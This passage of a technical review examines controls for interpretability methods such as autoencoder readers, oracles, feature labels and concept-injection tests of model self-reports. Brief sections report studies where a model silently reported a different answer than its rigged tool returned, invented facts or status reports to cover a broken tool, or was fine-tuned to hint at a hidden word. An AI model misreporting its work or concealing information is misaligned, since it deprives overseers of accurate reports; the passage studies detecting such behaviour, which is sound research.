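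Bazzani and Mossing then trained an NLA that receives the states from layers 8 to 35 together. It was more sensitive to both the six secret words and the injected concepts, though they note that the second result is unsurprising because the concepts were injected at layer 12. An NLA that reads several layers is less likely to miss information, but its readout doesn't show which layer the information came from unless the investigator replaces the layers one at a time.

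The choice of layer may also affect tests that change the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read their models at a single layer, two-thirds of the way through. In one experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of how Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme, and added the resulting change to the model's state. This worked only about half the time. One reason they suggest is that the plan may matter most at a different layer.

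Training a separate reader for each layer means that no reader is used on a layer it wasn't trained on. Bauer and colleagues did this for oracles and scored 0.025 higher on AObench with layer 22, 62% of the way through the model, than with layer 18. Feeding in layers 21 to 25 together helped further. But each layer then has a different reader, so a small difference between layers may come from the readers' training. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released were each trained on states from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model, so an investigator can switch among those three layers while using the same reader and staying within its training range.

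### Counting a success at any layer

With Patchscopes, the investigator also chooses which layer to insert the state into. In their benchmark of factual questions, Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting an item as correct if inserting the state into any of the 32 layers produced the answer.

If one output contains the right answer by luck with probability p, and the outputs are independent, the probability of at least one lucky hit is

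1 − (1 − p)³²

This is 28% for p = 1%, 48% for p = 2% and 81% for p = 5%. The actual inflation is smaller because real outputs from neighbouring layers resemble each other. It is largest when there are few plausible answers, as with favourite sports.

The scores fell sharply when Li and colleagues allowed only one source layer and one insertion layer. Having fewer attempts does not explain the whole drop, because the original scores were averages over 15 source layers.

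The rule also discards what a layer swap is meant to measure, because a word that appears at one of 32 insertion layers counts as much as a word that appears at all of them. An investigator can instead choose the insertion layer on one set of questions and report the score on another. If all 32 outputs have to count, the baselines need 32 attempts as well. The same corrections apply when an investigator reads many token positions and reports the one whose readout fits best.

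### Claims that recur across tokens

Individual claims in NLA explanations are often false, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more weight on claims that recur at several positions. To test this, they ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token's state also appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The test covered only claims about the input text, since nobody can check a claim about the model's thinking in the same way.

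A word's recurrence at neighbouring positions is weak confirmation because neighbouring states share much of their content. Bazzani and Mossing trained a model to reconstruct hidden states from only the last 12 tokens of text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. An NLA that read the states of 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. Much of a state can thus be predicted from the last 12 tokens, and two neighbouring positions share 11 of those tokens. The reader is also the same at both positions, so a word that it tends to produce regardless of the state will recur too.

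Suppose an NLA makes a certain false claim at 30% of positions. If its errors were independent, the explanations at three given neighbouring positions would all contain the claim 2.7% of the time. If the errors always occurred together, all three would contain it 30% of the time. Three matching explanations therefore count as somewhere between one and three independent observations.

A position swap is more informative when it includes positions where the claim should be absent. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations mentioned deception at the token where the model misreported the result, but not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy,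 not that it had planned to deceive. An investigator who trusted only claims that recur across positions would have discounted the mention of deception.

The reasoning assumes that if the earlier explanations don't mention something, the state didn't contain it, but NLAs often miss things that are present. If an NLA mentions something at only 20% of the positions where it is present, and its misses are independent, the explanations at five such positions in a row will all omit it about a third of the time.

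How often a true claim should recur across positions depends on what it is about. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLA mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when the model had invented a fact or a status report to cover for a broken tool, the NLA's explanations were about equally likely to mention the invention at every position in the invented passage. Averaging states over a wider window therefore made secret words harder to recover, but it made inventions easier to detect until the window extended beyond the passage.

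### When the position gives away the answer

A reader may also do well because a state reveals its position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed two controls for this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They worked with linear probes, but the controls apply equally to verbal readouts.

In one experiment, researchers had two models solve problems from 25 tasks step by step and saved the hidden states. They then inserted each state into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if that run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. A probe learned to predict the label from the state. But earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could predict the label well just by estimating a state's position.

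For the origin control, every state at a given position gets the same random label. For example, all states at position 40 might be labeled "recovering" and all states at position 41 "failed", whatever happened in each case. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each state's position.

The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer show which question's state recovered the answer. A probe can then beat chance only by predicting each position's success rate.

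The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the states contain some information about their position. The within-position control shows that this information accounts for little of the probes' success, and the real probes beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models. The averages don't show one failure, on questions about causal judgement, where Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

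Neither control removes differences between questions. Most states from an easy question recover the answer, so a probe might detect that a question is easy and give all its states a high score. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for that.

An oracle asked "Is the model close to the right answer?" at many points in a chain of reasoning might also rely on position, answering "yes" more often towards the end whether or not the model is close. To rule this out, the investigator can compare the oracle's answers for states from different problems at the same position.

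### One text read in several models

Swapping the model avoids the main problem with swapping the context, because the entire text can stay the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with four open models. Each model had three versions, fine-tuned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. The paper used the original model's NLA to read all three versions, without training the NLA further.

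The explanations named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of positions, but these include positions in the models' replies, which differ between versions and contain hints. The stricter comparison covers only the user's message and the formatting tokens around it, which are identical for all three versions.

| Model | Own word, all positions | Own word, identical text | Another version's word, identical text |
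|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Neither text inversion nor the reader's own knowledge can explain this result, because the text and the reader were the same for all three versions. The difference must come from the states, and it appears before the model has written any hint.

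The rest of each explanation is less reliable. When the user asked "What is the secret word in this text?", the researchers compared the explanations for the three versions of Gemma 3 12B at one token of the prompt. Each explanation mentioned the right word for its version (moon, ship or snow), but presented it as part of a quiz or word puzzle. The one for "ship" described a list of definitions and trivia that the prompt didn't contain. The model swap supports the claim that the state represents "ship", but not the explanation's account of where the word came from.

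Fine-tuning a model to hint at one word in every conversation probably leaves an unusually strong trace in its states, so the method may not succeed with subtler differences. It also needs versions of the same model. Unrelated models have states in different formats, and a reader trained on one may fail on another for that reason alone.

### When the readout does not change

A failed swap has at least three possible explanations. The reader may be insensitive to a real difference between the states. The swap may have left the relevant part of the state unchanged. Or the reader may be working on layers it was not trained to read.

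A linear probe can help separate the first two. If a probe can tell the two sets of states apart on new inputs and the reader can't, the reader is missing a difference that is present. If the probe fails too, the difference may be absent, or present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Testing on new inputs is essential. In *Current Activation Oracles*, a probe for sycophancy reached an AUROC of 0.77 and the oracle reached 0.60, but the researchers evaluated the probe on its training examples. They acknowledge that it may have memorised them, so the comparison doesn't show that the oracle missed anything.

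Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA's explanations show when a cue has misled a model, but the state it read may have been the same whether or not the cue had misled the model. They showed 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3 8B with a black square next to each correct answer, then one question with the square next to a wrong answer. In some cases the square misled the model, and in others the model would have given the same wrong answer without it. The NLA always read the state over the last square, and a language model judged from the explanation which kind of case it was. Changing the NLA didn't improve the results, and neither did training beyond the first 100 of 500 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the state contains little information about what the model would have done without the square.

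To check for the third explanation, the investigator can repeat the swap at a layer the reader was trained on. It also helps to include a swap known to change the state, such as one between two secret-word models. If the reader doesn't detect that change either, its output can't settle the original question.

Finally, the oracle's scores for "yes" and "no" can shift without changing its answer. The missing-information test compared only the classifications, so it would not have detected such a shift.

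## Checking automatic labels of neurons and features against random networks

A model swap can also replace all of a model's weights with random numbers, which removes everything the model has learned. Researchers have used this control mainly on automatic labels, the short descriptions that one language model writes for a neuron or feature of another. If the labels for a random network score as well as those for a trained one, a good score is not evidence that a label describes something the model learned.

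### Making and scoring a label

Most recent labels describe the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each z is the activation of one feature, each d is that feature's direction, and b is a constant vector. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* labels and scores a feature in four steps:

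1. Run the target model and the autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the label to a scoring model, together with new passages, only some of which activate the feature.
4. Compare the scoring model's predictions with the real activations.

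In one case, passages containing "return", "circle back" and "forced to retreat" led to a label about movement or change, often a return or reversal.

There are several ways to score a label. In detection, the scoring model uses the label to predict whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, OpenAI's original method, it predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

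*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose its label is "the word 'stop'", and a detection test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The scoring model accepts all 50 active passages and one random passage that mentions a bus stop, so the detection score is 99 out of 100. If the investigator replaces the random passages with 50 that contain "stop" in other phrases, the scoring model accepts all 100 and the score falls to 50, the same as guessing. The label was too broad in both tests, but the first test lowered the score by only one point because only one of its random passages contained "stop".

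### What the labelling model adds

A language model can find a theme in almost any set of passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features of Gemma 3 27B by hand, along with their labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature labels. For 155 features, they found no coherent pattern in the passages that activated the feature most. They judged the label accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the full sample.

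A label can also sound right even though new texts written from it don't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all, and it instead responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled as third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

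The choice of passages also affects both the label and its score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that labels based only on a feature's strongest activations were often concise and specific but missed much of its other activity. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activations could be too vague to mean much. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored labels only on random text fragments, without the strongest activations, the scores fell considerably, although the autoencoder's features still scored higher than the baselines.

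Four controls help to separate the labelling model's contribution from the feature's:

| Control | What the investigator does | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rival label | Scores another feature's label on this feature's passages | The label is too general to identify the feature |
| Shuffled activations | Assigns the activation values to random passages, then labels and scores on new passages | The scoring procedure rewards patterns that don't exist |
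| Random direction | Labels a random direction in the trained model's states | Almost any direction can earn a good label |
| Random network | Gives the target model random weights and repeats the whole procedure | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |

### Labels from other neurons

The first thorough test of automatic labels, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), used the rival-label control. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the GPT-2 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

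The neurons were active on 64% of the words that the labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's labels contained information about their neurons. But they were much less accurate than expected from their simulation scores.

Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a hypothetical neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The simulation test used five passages with top activations and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the mistake has no effect on the score.

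They then tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. One of their illustrations works as follows:

1. Give the model "The year after 2023 is", which it completes with "2024".
2. Run it on "The year after 2000 is" and save the activations of the neurons whose labels mention years.
3. Run the first prompt again with the saved activations in place of the original ones.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "2001".

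The experiment compared three sets of neurons for each task: those chosen by GPT-4's labels, those chosen at random, and those chosen by how closely their activity followed the relevant words. Neurons chosen by their labels changed the model's answers about as often as random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activity did far better, which shows that the experiment could detect causally important neurons and that the labels had mostly failed to identify them. However, no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, so the failure may be partly due to using neurons as the unit of description, and not to the labels. This is one reason later work moved to features.

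Labels for features can still be too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features across 18 layers. A shared label isn't necessarily wrong, since a model may well represent plural nouns at many layers, but a detection score can't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones.

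McCann proposes a harder test for this. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the scoring model gets f's label and two passages, one that activates only f and one that activates only g, and picks the passage that better matches the label. The score is the share of pairs in which it picks the passage that activates f. If the label "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the score is about 0.5, even if the label did well in ordinary detection. McCann reports no experimental results, and with eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test would take about 32 times as much computation as a detection score.

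### From saliency maps to language models

The random-weights control comes from work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular kinds of map depended on the classifier at all. In one test, they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a classifier on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

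Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. Other maps were harder to judge by eye. With integrated gradients, for example, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, but the positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original map.

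*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the images. In its experiments, guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the right answer. The objection applies to text too. If a feature responds to a single word, its label can be accurate even if the network has learned little, so labels for a random network may be as accurate as labels for a trained one.

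### Features of untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to automatic labels. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- a model with random numbers in every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
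- the same, but with the trained input embeddings left in place;
- the model's original weights from before training;
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that "paper" never looks the same twice.

They trained new sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the hidden states had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 random features from each autoencoder.

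For the largest model, the fuzzing results of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as model size increased. The results remained similar when Heap and colleagues changed the size of the autoencoders and, on some models, trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text.

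Many features of the random networks responded to a single word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, all three printed examples for one feature contained the word "trainers", which in one case meant shoes. Llama's label covered people who train others, but also units of measurement and abbreviations for technical standards. In a partly random model, one feature responded to the fragment "lat", and Llama made this simple pattern sound abstract by labelling it with a list that included nouns, places, people, organisations, time and concepts.

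### What a random network still contains

A random network preserves information about its input. If the token "papers" always enters as the same vector, an autoencoder can find a feature for it many layers later. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active concepts, x = Dz, where z lists the concepts and the matrix D gives their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same concepts active. The noise control supports this explanation, because its scores fell to chance when tokens no longer had consistent vectors.

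Random networks may also create some structure themselves. In toy experiments, a small random network turned unstructured noise into outputs that an autoencoder could describe with few active features. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect explains their main result.

A label such as "the word 'papers'" can therefore be perfectly accurate for a random network, so its score isn't evidence that a feature reflects learned computation. The study shows only that the average label score doesn't reveal such features, not that trained models lack them.

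A different measure did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activation was distributed over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but tended to stay lower in the random models.

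Entropy alone doesn't distinguish the trained model, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. The trained model differed in having features with both high entropy and good label scores. These features responded to many different words, yet a short label still predicted when they would be active. An investigator can test a single feature in a similar way by also scoring a label that only names the feature's most frequent token. If the automatic label doesn't score higher, it gives no useful information beyond that token.

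### Random directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the target model intact, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the target model. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where each state has 2,304 numbers, and their autoencoders had 73,728 features. In one version, the "frozen encoder", the patterns that trigger each feature kept their random starting values, and training changed only the thresholds and the decoder. In another, the "soft-frozen decoder", training could change each feature's direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8.

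For each autoencoder, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 random features, using up to 15 passages per feature. It then predicted whether each feature was active in 100 passages, half of which activated it. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The table gives the other results for the same type of autoencoder.

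| Autoencoder | FVE | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing facts through features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores don't guarantee that features are meaningful. The soft-frozen result is weaker support for this than it looks, because a soft-frozen direction can contain a great deal that the autoencoder has learned. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 worsened the two right-hand measures only slightly, but the study reports no label scores for that setting.

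Second, a label depends on which passages activate a feature, and the encoder determines those passages. In the soft-frozen version, the encoder trained freely. Freezing the encoder is closer to labelling random directions, and label scores dropped sharply in that version. Some of its features still earned good labels, which is not surprising, since the passages whose states in a trained model lie furthest along a random direction may well have something in common.

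FVE separated the fully trained autoencoders from the partly random ones in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues ran across two models. The concept test did so in 21 comparisons and the editing test in 20, but each version had only three training runs, so these tests may have missed some real differences. However, FVE doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one. In Heap and colleagues' study, autoencoders reconstructed the states of both reasonably well. A high FVE also doesn't show that the features are the right ones. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

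### How stable the scores are

Comparisons between trained and random networks use average scores. The score of an individual label is much less dependable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which divides the variance much as the crossed design for paraphrase tests does:

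stability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means that a feature's scores under different conditions are no more alike than the scores of unrelated features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

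| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of example passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The labelling model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the finished label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a label had little effect on detection and simulation scores, and replacing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as the labelling model had a somewhat larger effect. Drawing new passages from the same texts changed the scores almost completely. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict. The labels stayed similar in meaning, so comparing them would not have revealed the change in scores.

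However, a value may be low because the scores are noisy, or because the features differ so little in quality that even modest noise reorders them. Scores can also differ between texts for a good reason. For example, a feature for computer code has little to respond to on Wikipedia.

Some averages varied less. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but its mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. A comparison between a trained and a random network therefore needs to use the same texts, number of passages per feature, labelling model and scoring method for both. The poor results for fuzzing also raise some doubt about Heap and colleagues' study, which relied mainly on fuzzing, though its detection scores led to the same conclusion.

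### Reading the direction instead of the examples

Meng and colleagues generate labels without example passages. Their method, SAEVerbalizer, adds a feature's direction to a language model's states at one layer and has the model name the concept. An activation oracle adds directions in much the same way, but SAEVerbalizer does so over the last four tokens of a fixed prompt and at an adjustable strength, normally 0.2 times the states' average length. The researchers trained the layers above that one on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and Neuronpedia labels, after a judge model had filtered out poor labels. They then tested the model on features it had not seen, using another language model to judge whether the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's.

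The best version, based on layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the reference for 52.3% of 1,000 features that passed the usual filter and for 56.1% of 1,000 that passed a stricter one. Without training, the same model agreed with it for 1.6% and 1.2%. The table shows how the results varied with the setup.

| What changed | Agreement, usual filter | Agreement, strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (five wordings) | 52.2–53.7% | 54.4–56.1% |
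| Adding the direction or blending it with the state (three strengths each) | 50.6–53.1% | 52.9–56.1% |
| Strength from 0.1 to 1.0 | 50.6–53.6% | 53.4–56.1% |
| Strength of 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.2% |

Meng and colleagues trained a new version of the reader for each prompt and tested it with that prompt. The small differences between prompts therefore show that several prompts work about equally well for training, but not that a trained reader would give the same label if someone reworded its prompt.

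The sharp drop at a strength of 0.01 and a transfer test are better evidence that the labels depend on the direction. In the transfer test, the method labelled features from a different autoencoder on the same layer without further training, and its labels agreed with the references for 64.4% and 65.9% of the features. Some of the new labels look more precise than the references. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer produced "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active.

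The labelling model still influences the new labels after the examples are removed, because the training labels came from example passages. The method has learned to predict what a model would write after reading such passages, and scoring it by agreement with Neuronpedia rewards this. The judge is also lenient, accepting broader, narrower and directly associated concepts. Comparing each new label with the reference for a different feature would show how much agreement arises by chance. The untrained model's 1% to 2% can't serve as that baseline, because its answers may not have resembled labels.

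The study also has no random-direction control. A reader trained to name a concept for every direction may also name one for a random direction, and the label wouldn't reveal that the direction represents no concept. A control could insert random directions at the same strength and have the judge compare the resulting labels with the references. This would show how often the judge accepts a fluent guess as correct.

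## Checking a model's reports about itself

Experimenters can test a self-report by changing the model's state while it runs and checking whether the report changes too. In concept injection, they do this by adding a vector that represents a chosen concept to the model's activations, so they know in advance which concept an accurate report would name.

### The injection experiment

Lindsey ran the experiment in six steps:

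1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and save the hidden state at the last token before the reply. Do the same for many other words, and subtract the average of their states. The difference, v, stands for "bread".
2. Start a new conversation with the prompt described earlier, in which a researcher announces that half of the trials will contain an injected "thought".
3. Add αv to the model's states at one layer, where α sets the strength. The injection starts just before the words "Trial 1" and continues through the model's reply.
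4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
5. Have a second language model grade the reply. A success must claim an injection, name the right concept, make the claim before mentioning the concept, and be coherent.
6. Repeat the conversation with nothing injected, which is a sham run, and count how often the model still claims an injection.

The order in step 5 matters because a model can notice an injection by reading its own words. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and then reported the injected word. A reader of the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

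Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models made no false claims in 100 sham runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, still far below 20%. But base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, made false claims fairly often, and none had more successes than false claims.

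Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. The 20% figure is therefore for a model more than a year old. Most newer results come from open models, because outsiders can't inject vectors into Claude.

Tests with random vectors gave an early hint that noticing an injection and naming it are separate abilities. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, even if it had detected something.

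Sham runs, in which nothing is injected, measure how often a model reports an injection anyway. They can't show why the model reports an injection when there is one, because the injected vector may affect the answer in ways unrelated to detecting it.

### A general push towards "yes"

The vector might simply make the model more likely to say "yes". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. A vector for bread might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming an injection would let it do so. Lindsey therefore told the model to describe a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which let it mention bread either way. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

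Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got a different result with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the scores the model gave "YES" and "NO" before it chose a word. Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 lower than "NO". The strongest injection at the earliest layer reduced this gap by 3.19, and judged by the change from the starting gap, the model appeared to detect 97.3% of such injections. But when they injected the same vectors and asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, "YES" gained 3.22 on "NO". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the detection and factual questions had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same general shift toward "YES" in this model.

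Counting written answers could have missed the shift. Even after the strongest injection, "NO" was still ahead by 0.77 on average, so the model would usually have kept answering "no". Lindsey's control counted answers, so it has this weakness. A push toward "yes" could be too weak to change a firm "no" about breathing underwater but strong enough to change a less firm "no" about injected thoughts. An investigator with access to the scores for "yes" and "no" can avoid the problem by comparing them.

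Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks in which a general push from the injection can't produce correct answers. In one, they injected a vector over one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other, they injected the same vector more strongly over one sentence than over another, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for one position could not help.

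Both abilities appeared only with injections in the first few layers, and performance fell to chance with injections in later layers. The model clearly used information about its altered states, but a vector added in an early layer may act much like a change to the words themselves. The study did not test whether the model would just as readily point to a sentence containing an odd word.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 words on two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection produced hardly any false "yes" answers to most of their 20 plain factual or personal questions. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen said "yes" in 22.7% of trials.

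They suspected that the push depended on the format of the prompt, so they still announced that something would happen on half of the trials but changed what that something was. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it could feel its hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

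In another control, the researchers injected a vector into the model and asked whether a *different* model, shown in a transcript, had received an injected thought. The transcript contained no evidence of whether it had. At many layers, the models answered "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves, so their self-reports at those layers are not evidence of introspection. At some earlier layers, including layer 30 of Qwen, the models reported an injection more often when asked about themselves than in any of these controls. Only this difference, not the full detection rate, is evidence of self-detection.

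The probabilities inside the models are also evidence against a uniform push toward "yes". Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the model denied that there had been an injection. In the middle layers, "yes" was far more probable relative to "no" than in sham runs, but the difference shrank near the output. On the plain questions, injection mostly made "yes" less probable.

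### Noticing an injection and naming it

The two large models noticed injections much more often than they identified them:

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Names the concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False claims in sham runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen was best at detecting injections at one layer and best at naming the injected concept at another. At the layer where it claimed an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of those replies, so at least 74% of its claims did not include the right concept.

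A model may name an injected concept correctly without introspecting. Adding a vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, so it can produce the right word without having recognised anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* uses Morris and Plunkett's term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without acting through the internal state.

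Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected the injection about as often, but from layer 50 upwards it mentioned the injected word much less often. Many of the correct names had apparently depended on the vector acting while Qwen wrote its answer.

They also changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to the injected word, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Sham runs still produced no false claims, so seeing an out-of-place word was not enough to make the models report an injection. The timing of Qwen's answers supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies, and correct names appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

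Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Their grading method weakens one of their arguments. They expected a mechanism sensitive to content to produce wrong guesses related to the injected concept, but found unrelated ones such as "apple". However, they had told the grading model to mark a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated to the concept, which excluded most related guesses from the wrong ones by definition. The models' low rate of naming the concept is better evidence, because it was low even though any related word counted as correct.

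### What the prompt contributes

Another possibility is that the wording of the prompt determines whether a model reports an injection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested 24 prompts on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They combined four descriptions of the intervention with six background conditions:

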